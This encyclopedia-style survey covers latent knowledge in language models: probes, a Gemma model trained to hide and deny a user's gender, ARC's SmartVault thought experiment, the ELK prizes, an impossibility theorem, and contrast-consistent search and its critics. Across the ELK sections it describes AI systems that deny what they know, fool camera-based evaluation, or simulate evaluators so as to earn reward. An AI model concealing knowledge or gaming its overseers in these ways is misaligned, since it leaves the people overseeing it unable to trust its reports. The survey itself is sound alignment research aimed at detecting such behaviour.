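# Latent knowledge in AI models: what a model knows beyond what it says

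## What "latent knowledge" means and what counts as knowing

Latent knowledge is information that an AI model represents internally but may not report. People who rely on a model's answers have reason to want that information too. The term is used mostly in research on language models, the systems behind chatbots, which write by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, made the term central to AI safety with its 2021 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Experimenters have since built tools for reading a model's internals, and philosophers have asked whether what the tools find should count as knowledge.

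In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) built a model that acts on a fact but denies knowing it. They took Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, and trained it further on 500 questions of the kind people ask about themselves, with answers that always suited a woman. (They trained a twin model on answers that suited a man.) For a question about daily iron intake, the training answer is 18 milligrams in the female version and 8 in the male version. Another 150 examples taught the model to refuse when a user asked it outright for their gender. The researchers then tested it on 400 multiple-choice questions whose answers depend on the user's gender. It did about as well as the original Gemma did when told the gender. When the original wasn't told, it scored close to chance.

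A smaller language model then acted as an auditor and tried to guess the secret. When it saw only a direct question and the model's reply, it was right about half the time, about the same as chance. With the best method for reading the model's internals, it was right 87% of the time. Accuracy rose to 98% when the researchers had the model write the user's next message instead of its own, which revealed the secret. This method needed no access to the internals.

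### Activations, probes and directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes every token's list, drawing on the lists of the tokens before it. These lists are the model's activations. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's list to compute a probability for every possible next token. Information passes only from earlier tokens to later ones, so in "The earth is round" the activations for "The" contain nothing about roundness. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) reason in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that if the model stores a judgement about the whole sentence, it should be in the activations for the last word, and probably in a late layer.

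A probe is a small classifier that tries to read one property off the activations. It never sees the text. The simplest kind multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and squashes the total into a value between 0 and 1:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w the list of weights, b a constant and σ the squashing function. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and p rises as h moves along it. If true and false statements separate along that direction, researchers call it a truth direction.

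A supervised probe learns from labeled statements, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" (true) and "The hyena has a freshwater habitat" (false). Training adjusts the probe's weights until p matches the labels, so this works only where people already know the answers. An unsupervised probe gets no labels and has to rely on a structural property that truth should have. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), for example, uses the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

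Probes are usually scored by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, while a value near 0 means that the probe separates true statements from false ones but scores the false ones higher. AUROC measures only ranking, so a probe can reach 1 and still give every statement, including the true ones, a score below 0.5.

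### Measuring what a language model knows

Well before ARC's report, researchers used a much simpler test of what language models know. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) gave models sentences with a gap, such as "Dante was born in ___". They counted a model as knowing the fact if it filled the gap correctly. They wrote one template by hand for each type of fact and acknowledged that, because another wording sometimes worked better, their scores were a lower bound on what the models knew.

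Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, tried to raise that bound by rewording the prompts. BERT, an early language model from Google, completed "DirectX is developed by" with "Intel", but it completed "DirectX is created by" with the right answer, "Microsoft". Jiang and colleagues collected alternative wordings from Wikipedia and made others by translating a prompt into German and back. Without any change to the model, choosing the best single prompt for each type of fact raised BERT's accuracy from 31.1% to 34.1%, and combining several prompts raised it to 39.6%. The test can also overstate what a model knows, since a system that always gave the most common answer for each type of fact would have scored 22.0%.

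Both of these tests look at a model's top answer. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, regard that as thin evidence, because the phrasing of a question, or the procedure that turns probabilities into words, can tip the result. They define knowledge by ranking. Take the fact that Paris is the capital of France. List the correct answers ("Paris", "the city of Paris") and the plausible wrong ones ("London", "NYC"), pair each correct answer with each wrong one, and let some scoring method S give every answer a number. Then

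K = (pairs in which S puts the correct answer above the wrong one) ÷ (all pairs)

averaged over the different ways of asking the question. This is close to an AUROC computed inside a single question, and K = 1 counts as perfect knowledge of the fact.

Gekhman and colleagues use the fact that K depends on S to define hidden knowledge. They compare external methods, which may use only the probabilities that the model assigns to its output, with internal methods, which may also use its activations. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal method gives a higher average K than every external method, by more than chance variation would explain.

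"Inside-Out: Hidden Factual Knowledge in LLMs" tested three open models with seven to nine billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers and added the right one if it had not come up. Their internal method, a linear probe, beat the external methods for every model and every type of fact. The average gap was 40%, ranging from 14% for Meta's Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 7.2% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though none of the model's 1,000 sampled answers was correct.

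One example concerns the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine also called B58. Asked to name the bus's manufacturer, Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and never produced "Volvo Buses". Ranking the candidate answers by output probability orders three of the eight pairs correctly (K = 3/8). Asking the model whether each candidate is correct, and ranking by the probability of "True", gives 5/8. The probe gets all eight pairs right.

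"Perfect knowledge" is a strong name for this. The probe ranked the two answers correctly, but it gave "Volvo Buses" a 0.465 chance of being correct and "Volvo" a 0.08 chance, so it rated each as more likely wrong than right. The test is also narrower than the definition, which requires the internal method to beat every possible external one. Gekhman and colleagues compared only three external methods, none of them trained, with a probe trained on a separate set of questions. For Llama, asking about each candidate answer instead of waiting for the model to produce it had already closed much of the gap between the external and internal methods. A better way of asking might close more, which is the same point Jiang and colleagues make about lower bounds.

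### Latent in what sense, and for whom

The literature uses "latent" in at least three senses. In the mildest, the model has stored a fact but a given prompt fails to retrieve it. For example, BERT can miss a fact about DirectX with one prompt and recall it with a better one. Gekhman and colleagues report an extreme version, in which the model fails to produce an answer it knows in a thousand attempts.

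In another sense, knowledge is latent when the model represents one thing while its output contradicts it, as when the gender model claims to have no information about the user. But a model can also store a fact without representing it at a given moment. Cywiński and colleagues suggest that their internal readings did worse than the text-only tricks because a model can refuse a direct question without recalling the secret, which leaves little of it in the activations to read.

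ARC's concern was with knowledge hidden from the person asking, whatever the model says. An AI may report such a thing quite openly, and the listener still has no means of telling whether the report is honest. ARC's own example is an AI that guards a diamond in a "SmartVault" whose cameras can be fooled. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, observe that ARC never specified for whom the knowledge is latent. They settle it by taking "latent" to mean latent for the questioner. The AI may see the fact directly, or it may have to infer it too. Their illustration is a drone that streams its camera and laser-scanner data to a human operator. Both parties receive the same data, but the scanner's output means nothing to the operator, and the drone's AI may have a much better idea of what is in front of it. (Friedl and colleagues go on to prove that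 no training on feedback about behaviour alone is certain to produce an honest agent.)

On this reading, the gender model's secret is latent for the auditor but plainly not for the user. Researchers can score experiments on unretrieved or contradicted knowledge because they looked up the facts or planted them. Gekhman and colleagues, for example, had an answer key for every question they asked. When knowledge is hidden from the questioner, by definition no such key exists, so success with unretrieved or contradicted knowledge is only indirect evidence about this third case.

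### Knowledge or belief

Philosophers generally hold that nobody can know something false, so "knowledge" is an awkward word for much of what these researchers are looking for. For example, one version of the gender model treats every user as a woman. When a man uses it, whatever it holds about his gender is false and cannot be knowledge, but an auditor would want to find it as much as if it were true. "Belief" fits better, and Friedl and colleagues build their formal definitions on it while keeping "knowledge" in its everyday sense.

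Some philosophers object to saying that a model "knows" or "believes" anything. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) gives the example of a model that completes "The first person to walk on the Moon was" with "Neil Armstrong". Shanahan argues that the model is really predicting which words are likely to come next, given the statistics of human writing. Knowing that "Burundi" tends to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" is different from knowing where Burundi is. On this view, a model contains knowledge as an encyclopedia does, without believing any of it. Training might well produce elaborate internal mechanisms, but Shanahan argues that they cannot be sensitive to truth, because the bare model has no access to a world against which to check its words. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) similarly argues that if a model has any beliefs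 at all, they are about correlations between tokens.

Levinstein and Herrmann reply that this confuses what a system is for with how it works. An investor may care only about profit, but she still needs beliefs about companies to make it. Similarly, keeping track of what is true may help a model predict the next word, since so much text is about the world. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) add in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that humans evolved to track the truth in some domains even though natural selection favoured offspring, not truth. Shanahan also required that a believer be able to update on evidence. In the 2024 journal version of *Still no lie detector for language models*, Levinstein and Herrmann answer that models do this in training and, temporarily, within a conversation.

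The reply shows that next-word training does not rule out beliefs, but it does not show that models have them. Levinstein and Herrmann acknowledge this. They call the question largely empirical and cite cases in which selection does not favour true beliefs. They also grant that a sceptic can still ask what makes an internal state a claim about Burundi and not just about the word "Burundi".

Shanahan (2024) narrows the disagreement in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, explaining that the earlier claim was about the proper use of the word "believe", not that models are "just" predictors and therefore cannot believe anything. On this account, the word normally applies to creatures that can go and check whether, say, a pot is full, and change what they do accordingly. It fits a system better as the system gains vision, the ability to fetch web pages and run code, or a body. Models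 with the first two are now ordinary products, so talk of belief is easier to justify by Shanahan's own standard than it was in 2022.

This reflects an older dispute about what a belief is. On one view, a belief is an internal state that represents the world as being some way and, together with the system's goals, steers what the system does. On the other, a belief is whatever best explains behaviour. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means treating a thing as a rational agent in order to predict it, fits this second view. So does the way decision theorists infer beliefs from choices. If someone can choose between getting a dollar if P is true and getting a dollar if Q is true, their choice reveals which they think is more likely.

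The two views disagree about whether a belief could exist without ever showing in behaviour. If belief is an internal state, it could, because the state might never be triggered, and someone who looked inside might still find it. If belief is whatever best explains behaviour, then a state that would make no difference in any circumstances explains nothing, so it doesn't count as a belief.

The gender model is an easier case than it first appears, because its secret constantly affects its behaviour, including the iron doses it gives. It can count as having a belief on both views, since even on the behavioural view its denials have to be weighed against everything else it does. The case of Gemma and the Volvo bus is harder. Judged by its behaviour, Gemma does not believe that Volvo Buses makes the B58. The internal view does not clearly imply otherwise, because on that view a belief must play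 some role in the model, and a probe's ability to rank the answers is no evidence that anything in Gemma relies on the same information.

### Four standards for an internal belief

Herrmann and Levinstein look for beliefs in a model's internal activations, for practical reasons. A language model cannot collect on a bet, and when they wrote, its behaviour consisted mostly of producing text. (Models that now carry out long tasks as agents give an observer more behaviour to study.) But researchers can inspect and alter every number in its activations. Herrmann and Levinstein look there for a representation of truth, meaning an internal mark the model uses to label a sentence as true or false, or as likely to some degree. They propose four standards for calling such a mark a belief, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

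*Accuracy* requires the readings to be mostly right on questions where one would expect the model to have true beliefs. We credit a model with beliefs to explain why it performs well, and a state that is usually wrong cannot explain that. For the gender model, accuracy has to mean agreement with what the experimenters trained in, and 87% is decent. But the reading came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into separate features, each with a short description in words. An active feature for "female" represents a concept, but does not by itself mark the sentence "the user is a woman" as true. It might be active merely because the conversation has turned to gender. Cywiński and colleagues partly answer this concern. On everyday questions, the same reading brought the auditor to 85% with the trained model and left it at 50% with the original Gemma. So the signal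 comes from the training, though this does not establish exactly what it represents.

*Coherence* requires the readings to be consistent with one another. High confidence in "Paris is in France" should go with low confidence in its negation, rewording a statement should not change its reading, and the method should also work on compounds such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". The gender model offers very little evidence about coherence. One of the cruder methods sometimes produced words for both genders at once and misled the auditor, which could be due to a fault in the method or an inconsistency in the model.

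*Uniformity* requires the same representation, read in the same way, across subjects. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that this standard is for the investigator's benefit, because without it nobody could take a probe trained on labeled facts and use it on unlabeled questions. The auditor did about equally well on everyday questions and on direct demands for the secret, so the gender reading generalizes a little. But it covers only one fact, and full uniformity would require a single representation of truth that works for facts about users, cities and arithmetic.

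*Use* requires the model to rely on the representation, as one relies on a belief, when it works out what to write. An experimenter can test this by changing the representation. For example, if a model advises taking an umbrella in the rain, the experimenter can push its activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards the false end of the supposed truth direction. If the model now recommends a newspaper instead, it was using that representation. The 400 multiple-choice questions show that the gender model acts on the user's gender, but not that it does so through the features the auditor read. To test that, someone would have to suppress those features and see whether the recommended iron dose drops from 18 milligrams to 8.

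Training a model to hide something may instil the behaviour without the belief. The LessWrong post that announced *Did you lie?* reports that most existing models trained this way do not verifiably believe the opposite of what they say. For *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) therefore trained 13 models that reason in writing before they answer, and checked that the hidden belief appeared in the reasoning and carried over to new tasks. The gender model passes something like the second check, since its 400 questions range well beyond iron. Cooney acknowledges that the first check favours beliefs that a model states in its written reasoning, which are the easiest to detect.

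## Knowledge the questioner cannot check: ARC's SmartVault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a building called the SmartVault, which holds a diamond. The building has many sensors and moving parts that could stop very sophisticated robberies if well coordinated. The owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot operate the machinery, so they build an AI to do it.

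The core of this AI is a predictor that takes the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show if the SmartVault carries those actions out. People rate forecast videos by how good the outcome looks, and another model learns to imitate their ratings. This means the owner can judge the footage without having to understand the actions. A search procedure tries many action sequences on the predictor and picks the one whose forecast gets the best rating.

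The search is flawed because it compares plans by how they look on camera. One plan might trap the robber at the door, while another might leave the pedestal empty and put a picture of the diamond in front of the lens. Both forecasts show a diamond on its pedestal, so both plans get the same rating, even though only the first protects the diamond. If plans that fake the camera image are easier to find than plans that stop the robber, a wide enough search will find them, even if no part of the system is trying to deceive anyone.

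The owner could install more cameras and point them at one another. Christiano and colleagues support this but don't want to depend on it, because a capable enough planner might get around all the cameras, and the owner would be in an arms race with the vault's own security system.

### Why the predictor "knows"

Their alternative is to ask the predictor what is going on. It forecasts the footage correctly even for a plan that tampers with the camera, and they argue that it could not do so unless its computation somehow accounted for the tampering. In one of their examples, a robber puts up a fake screen that rips long after the theft. To forecast the rip, the predictor has to keep track of the screen while the footage still looks normal.

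Christiano and colleagues do not define knowledge, but they list informal signs of it. One is that some feature of the computation reliably tracks the fact and thereby improves the predictor's performance at its task. This is close to the standard philosophers have proposed for belief, because the predictor has to use the information and not merely contain it.

Without a definition, ARC sticks to cases that nobody would dispute. A wrong answer counts as a failure only if the model understands the question, the answer is unambiguously wrong, and the model knows that it is wrong. Suppose the model predicts that the camera will keep showing a diamond because the plan swaps the real one for a convincing fake. The owner asks whether the diamond is still in the room, and the model answers "yes". The model understands the question if it can predict how people talk about diamonds and rooms, even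 in hypothetical cases. The answer is unambiguously wrong because the real diamond is no longer in the building. The model knows this because it correctly predicts the effects of a swap while denying that there was one. If the swap had fooled the model too, a wrong answer would not count as a failure.

### Two reporters with the same training record

To answer questions, the system needs a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's computation and replies in words. The obvious way to train it is on situations that people fully understand. A weak AI operates the machinery, so people can follow events on the video and any tampering is clumsy enough to see. People label what happened, hoping that the reporter will also answer honestly about plans that nobody can follow. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible at first sight, because the predictor has already worked out what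 is happening and putting that into words may be the most natural way to answer.

To see how it could fail, they assume that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a network of variables in which arrows show which variables depend on which, and evidence about some variables changes the probabilities of the others. The predictor's net might have a variable for what is at each point (x, y, z) in space. A person's net might have a single variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country".

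A direct translator converts the predictor's variables into the person's. It goes through the points until it finds the diamond, then answers with whichever of the person's options covers those coordinates. If the diamond is far away, the answer is "out of the country", whatever the camera shows. A human simulator uses only the actions and the video. It works out what a person who saw them would believe and gives that as its answer.

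The two reporters differ only where people get things wrong:

| What happened | Person's label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond safe, camera working | in the vault | in the vault | in the vault |
| Clumsy theft in full view | gone | gone | gone |
| Diamond safe, but the person misreads the video | gone | in the vault | gone |
| Theft behind a perfect screen (never in the training data) | in the vault | gone | in the vault |

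Training adjusts the reporter to reduce its loss, which measures how far its answers differ from the labels. If every label is correct, both reporters have zero loss, so the loss on this data is no basis for choosing between them.

Labelling errors favour the human simulator over the direct translator. Suppose that people mislabel 50 of 10,000 situations in a predictable way, perhaps because a certain kind of glare always fools them. The human simulator reproduces all 50 mistakes and keeps its perfect score. The direct translator gives 50 true answers that training counts as errors, so training pushes the reporter away from honesty.

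### Three attempts at better data

Christiano and colleagues test ideas on paper, in a game between a "builder" and a "breaker". The builder proposes a way to train the reporter, and the breaker describes a situation in which that training would produce a bad reporter. The situation has to be possible, but it need not be likely. The researchers use this strict standard because a method that works on human-level AI might fail soon afterwards, with little warning. As a result, the game can reject methods that would work in practice. Some optimists expect training on easy questions to produce honest answers to hard ones, and a merely possible counterexample does not show that they are wrong.

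The builder might start by getting labels from a trusted person who knows more than the camera shows. This person operates the SmartVault, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9. An observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing, and concludes the diamond is safe. A reporter that simulates this observer now gets answers wrong in training.

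The breaker replies with a reporter that simulates a more thorough person, who checks all hundred. This reporter catches anything a human operator could devise, so it passes training. It fails later, when the AI corrupts the camera's memory by exploiting a fact about transistors that no human knows.

So the builder tries to extend what humans know. AI assistants do research and explain their findings, and the operator uses the new knowledge to devise subtler tampering and label it correctly. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that these assistants are honest. The predictor learned through gradient descent, the standard training procedure, which adjusts a network's weights towards better predictions whether or not anyone can follow what the network is learning. They object that research people can follow may be a much slower and more expensive way to reach the same knowledge.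 For example, a future version of AlphaFold, an AI that predicts the shapes of proteins, might cost far less to train than a system that could also explain why each protein folds as it does.

Christiano and colleagues want a solution that needs only slightly more computation than training the AI without it. Research done within that budget may not uncover everything the predictor has learned. A reporter could then pass every check by simulating the best-informed person the budget allows, but miss any tampering that relies on something the research did not uncover.

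The builder can also skip the research and look for the best model of the world directly. A speculative proposal called imitative generalization searches through possible changes to people's Bayes net and keeps the one that lets them predict the footage best. If it works, people get a model of the world as good as the predictor's and can use it to label situations. But the search selects only for prediction, so the best net may have no variable for "diamond" or "robber". People could then predict the footage perfectly and still not know how to tell whether the diamond is in the room.

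Christiano and colleagues call this an ontology mismatch. An ontology here is the set of things and categories someone uses to describe the world, and they use "ontology identification" to mean working out which parts of the AI's model correspond to which human concepts. The (x, y, z) example is a mild case because that predictor still has a value for "diamond". A predictor that tracked only atoms would be harder to translate. But Christiano and colleagues think a mismatch as tidy as the atoms-only one is unlikely, and they worry more about messy models whose parts match no concept a person would recognize.

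Christiano and colleagues compared the task to receiving the code that runs our universe from aliens who simulate it. People might match the code to everyday objects within a few years, and the right match might be obvious once they saw it. But Christiano and colleagues could not describe how people would check a proposed match for whatever model they might face. They were also unsure whether this was 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty.

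### Penalizing the human simulator

When the labels cannot separate the two reporters, regularization might. It adds a penalty to the loss, so that training favors the reporter with the smaller penalty when both answer equally well. Complexity is a natural thing to penalize, because a human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, while a direct translator needs only a kind of dictionary. But the model of human reasoning has a fixed size and the dictionary may grow with the predictor, so the human simulator could be simpler if the predictor is large enough.

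Christiano and colleagues found penalizing computation time more promising, because the direct translator can reuse work that the predictor has already done. They could not rule out that a clever enough set of training questions would make honesty the faster policy.

In early 2022, ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered the public between $5,000 and $50,000 for a training strategy for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). One winning idea, from Sam Marks, was to require the reporter to be continuous. ARC's *ELK prize results* explains this with a robber who puts up a screen that shows a film of the undisturbed room. The screen takes a second to go up on the first attempt, and half as long on each attempt after that. By the tenth attempt, it takes about two thousandths of a second and goes up between two frames of video, so a viewer notices nothing.

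The world hardly changes between the ninth attempt and the tenth, so a direct translator gives nearly the same answers about both, but a human simulator switches from "gone" to "in the vault". Training could therefore penalize a reporter whose answers change a lot when the predictor's activations change only a little.

This works only if small changes in the activations correspond to small changes in the world. A predictor might represent the world as a set of sentences, where inserting "not" into "the diamond is in the vault" barely alters the set but reverses the meaning. An honest reporter's answers would then have to change sharply in response to small changes in the activations, so the penalty can favour the human simulator. Requiring the predictor to use a smoother representation does not reliably help, because small differences in the world can have large effects. For example, a slight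 difference in a ball's momentum can put it somewhere quite different a few seconds later.

ARC received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000 in 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, with no one receiving more than $20,000. To win a prize, a proposal had to survive the counterexamples ARC had already published. ARC then gave new counterexamples to the main families of proposals. It reported that most submissions explored approaches it had considered before.

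### An impossibility theorem

A game of counterexamples deals with one strategy at a time, and a builder can always hope for a better one. In June 2026, Friedl and colleagues proved a result about a whole class of strategies. One of their examples is an AI that judges whether pieces of computer code are correct, while a human engineer grades its verdicts. The theorem rests on five premises:

1. The AI and its developers describe the world with the same variables, and each question refers unambiguously to one of them. This sets ontology mismatch aside.
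2. An answer is honest if it is the one that the AI itself considers most probable, given what it observes. An honest answer can therefore be false.
3. The reward depends only on what the evaluator can observe. An answer earns 1 if it matches the evaluator's own best guess, and 0 otherwise.
4. The evaluator is right in every training situation but would be wrong in at least one situation outside training.
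5. The training strategy is indifferent between capable agents, which means that it may produce any agent that earns the highest possible reward in the training situations.

In training, the engineer's best guess about each piece of code is correct. An AI can therefore earn the maximum reward either by working out the truth and reporting it honestly or by predicting what the engineer would say. By the fifth premise, training may produce either kind of AI. If code seen after training contains a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice, only the honest AI will report it. Friedl and colleagues call the other kind an "evaluation simulator", a term that covers ARC's human simulator as well as AIs that simulate non-human evaluators.

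A companion theorem covers an evaluator that makes mistakes during training. If the AI can learn the pattern behind those mistakes, every agent that earns the maximum reward is an evaluation simulator. This formalizes the point about glare. Random mistakes need not have the same effect, because no agent can predict them.

The main theorem shows that even if developers never grade an answer wrongly, their grades alone cannot guarantee an honest AI. It does not establish how likely an honest AI is, so honesty could still be the usual result. The proof also relies on the premise of indifference, which Friedl and colleagues leave out of their abstract. The abstract states only that no strategy based on feedback about behaviour can be certain to work. Real training is not indifferent, because gradient descent finds some solutions more easily than others. Feedback on answers could be enough if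 gradient descent has a strong enough bias towards direct translators, but whether it does is an empirical question.

Some strategies that use the model's internals also fall outside the theorem, because a penalty on how a reporter uses the activations can differ between two reporters that give identical answers. Marks's continuity penalty is an example. Friedl and colleagues suggest that future work study feedback from tools that read a model's internals. ARC has individual counterexamples to strategies like these but no general proof against them.

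### What ARC has said since

In December 2021, Christiano and colleagues were optimistic about making significant progress toward a solution by the end of 2022, and hoped at least to understand clearly what made the problem difficult. Christiano himself was more cautious, giving perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution is possible and a 25% chance of major progress within a year.

By November 2022, ARC had a new approach. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes checking whether the diamond appears on camera for the normal reason. Normally its image stays the same because light keeps reflecting off the same stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps in a fake between two frames, the image stays the same because the robber copied the diamond's appearance. An explanation of the predictor's behaviour on ordinary footage would not cover the swap, so the system could raise an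 alarm. Nobody would need to find the part of the model that represents "diamond". But ARC had not yet adequately defined "explanation", and it thought there was a good chance that finding the explanations would be impossible.

ARC's later posts moved further from the original question. In 2024, ARC's *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* described most of the approaches in the 2021 report as "alternatives that we are no longer pursuing". The following year, ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) set the more concrete goal of estimating how often a model's outputs would be catastrophic, and doing so more efficiently than by running the model on random inputs. If a catastrophe requires three independent events, each with a chance of one in a million, someone who understands this structure can estimate the overall risk from about three million samples, instead of the roughly 10<sup>18</sup>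 needed without that understanding. This estimate relies on a detector that recognizes catastrophes, and a clever model might fool it, much as a plan might fool the vault's camera. The post treats that problem as mostly out of scope, but sketches an answer based on anomaly detection in a footnote.

In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (June 2026), ARC researcher Michael Winer lists anomaly detection as an optional part of the agenda, "mostly on the back burner", and writes that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined conjecture. Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano also argues that no way of structuring training on behaviour can penalize a model that behaves well only to avoid being caught. The impossibility theorem leads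 to a similar conclusion.

ARC has done little experimental work on the SmartVault problem itself. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account, describes ELK as an idea that made philosophical sense but was hard to turn into experiments on current models. In November 2022 ARC did suggest some small test cases, such as a grid world in which a robot pushes rocks and a diamond around in front of two cameras. It expected these to be easy, because in such a simple world there is little reason for a human simulator to be easier to learn than a direct translator, so ordinary training on labeled examples should be enough.

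## Finding knowledge without labels: contrast-consistent search and its critics

In ARC's problem, people's labels cannot separate an honest reporter from a human simulator. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to find a model's knowledge without labels. They relied on the fact that truth obeys logic. If "cats are mammals" is true, its negation is false, whatever anyone believes. They reasoned that few other features in a model behave this way, so they might find the model's own representation of truth by searching its activations for a direction that gives a statement and its negation opposite values. They called the method contrast-consistent search (CCS) and presented it as progress on an experimental version of ARC's worst-case problem.

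### How CCS works

CCS takes a list of yes-no questions and writes each one twice, once with each answer, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The two texts form a contrast pair. The researchers run the model on both and record the activations for the last token of each, h⁺ for the "Yes" text and h⁻ for the "No" text.

These activations should differ for two reasons: the texts end in different words, and one text is true while the other is false. Normalization tries to remove the difference in wording. It subtracts the average of all the "Yes" activations (μ⁺) from each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts:

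h̃⁺ = h⁺ − μ⁺ and h̃⁻ = h⁻ − μ⁻

This removes whatever the "Yes" texts have in common. If about half of them are true, they don't have truth in common, so this doesn't remove it.

A linear probe then turns each normalized list into a probability that the text is true, p = σ(w · h̃ + b). Training leaves the language model alone and adjusts only w and b, so as to minimize the sum of two losses, averaged over all the pairs:

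consistency loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

confidence loss = [the smaller of p⁺ and p⁻]²

Suppose the probe gives "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and "No" a probability of 0.2. If "No" has a 0.2 chance of being true, "Yes" should have a 0.8 chance, so the consistency loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01. The confidence loss is 0.2² = 0.04. CCS then averages the two estimates for "Yes", which gives ½(0.9 + 0.8) = 0.85, and answers yes because the average is above 0.5.

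Neither loss would work alone. A probe that output 0.5 for every statement would have a consistency loss of 0, because 0.5 and 0.5 add up to 1, but its confidence loss would be 0.25 on every pair. A probe that output 0 for every statement would have a confidence loss of 0, but its consistency loss would be 1.

These formulas don't determine which end of the scale means "true". A probe that gives every true text 1 and every false text 0 has zero loss, and so does a probe that does the opposite. Burns and colleagues scored both readings against the answer key and kept the better one, so their evaluation used labels for this one choice. They also sketched a way to make the choice without labels, which is to join two statements that the probe puts on opposite sides with "and". The compound has to be false, so the side it lands on is the false side. This requires the model to handle compounds,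 and they described it only as possible in principle.

### The results in 2022

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, with tasks such as judging whether a review is positive, sorting news by topic and choosing the likelier end of a story. They left T0 out of the averages because it had been trained on nine of the datasets. For the other five models, CCS answered 71.2% of the questions correctly on average. The models' own answers were correct 62.8% of the time, or 67.2% after calibration, which shifts the threshold so that each answer comes up half the time. A probe trained on the labels reached 83.7%.

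A gain of four points is modest, but CCS achieved it without using labels or the models' answers. It also seemed to find something that wasn't specific to one dataset, since probes trained only on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy on other datasets. The researchers also tested a version of the model DeBERTa that was trained only to fill in hidden words. They gave it reviews with no words hidden, so its output was of little use. CCS still classified 93.7% of the reviews correctly, compared with 71.6% for a method that relied on the output.

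The test closest to the idea of latent knowledge used a misleading prompt. Before each question, the researchers inserted a series of absurd answers, such as one placing the 1992 Olympics on the moon. They hoped the models would imitate these and get questions wrong that they could otherwise answer correctly. Only UnifiedQA, a model trained to answer questions, was substantially misled. Its calibrated accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%.

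This is weak evidence that CCS can find what a model knows when its output is false. It rests on one model, UnifiedQA, which may have performed badly only because the prompt was unusual. Burns and colleagues report in a footnote that inserting correct answers had a similar effect. They did not test CCS on a model that was lying, because they knew of no established way to do so.

### Any yes-no feature can reach zero loss

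In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues disputed the premise that few features other than truth are consistent in this way. Their proof takes any yes-no feature of the questions, such as whether a question mentions an animal, and sets f to 1 if the question has that feature and 0 if it doesn't. It then considers a probe that assigns f to the "Yes" text and 1 − f to the "No" text.

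- For a question that mentions an animal, p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0. The consistency loss is [1 − (1 − 0)]² = 0. The smaller probability is 0, so the confidence loss is 0 too.
- For any other question, p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1. The consistency loss is [0 − (1 − 1)]² = 0, and the confidence loss is again 0.

The averaged answer is ½[f + (1 − (1 − f))] = f. The probe has the lowest possible loss, but it detects only whether a question mentions an animal. The same steps work for any other feature. (A real probe's outputs never quite reach 0 or 1, so its loss can only approach zero.) A companion theorem shows that swapping true and false on selected questions can turn any probe CCS might find into a probe for any other feature. The loss stays the same, provided the confidence loss treats values near 0 and near 1 alike.

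These theorems show that other solutions exist, but not that training finds them. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that a linear probe may not be able to express them. For example, if a model's activations don't encode whether a question mentions an animal, no probe can detect it. But the proof does remove the theoretical reason for expecting CCS to find truth. The loss does not favour truth over other features, so the outcome depends on which feature is most prominent in the activations.

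### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues tested what CCS finds in practice by adding distractions to the text. Their main model was Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind. In one experiment, the task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and they added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. They trained 50 CCS probes that differed only in their random starting weights. The probes classified the reviews well on ordinary prompts, but on the altered prompts their accuracy fell to about 50%, and many of them separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly instead. A supervised probe still classified the reviews well, so the model's activations still contained the information about whether a review was positive or negative.

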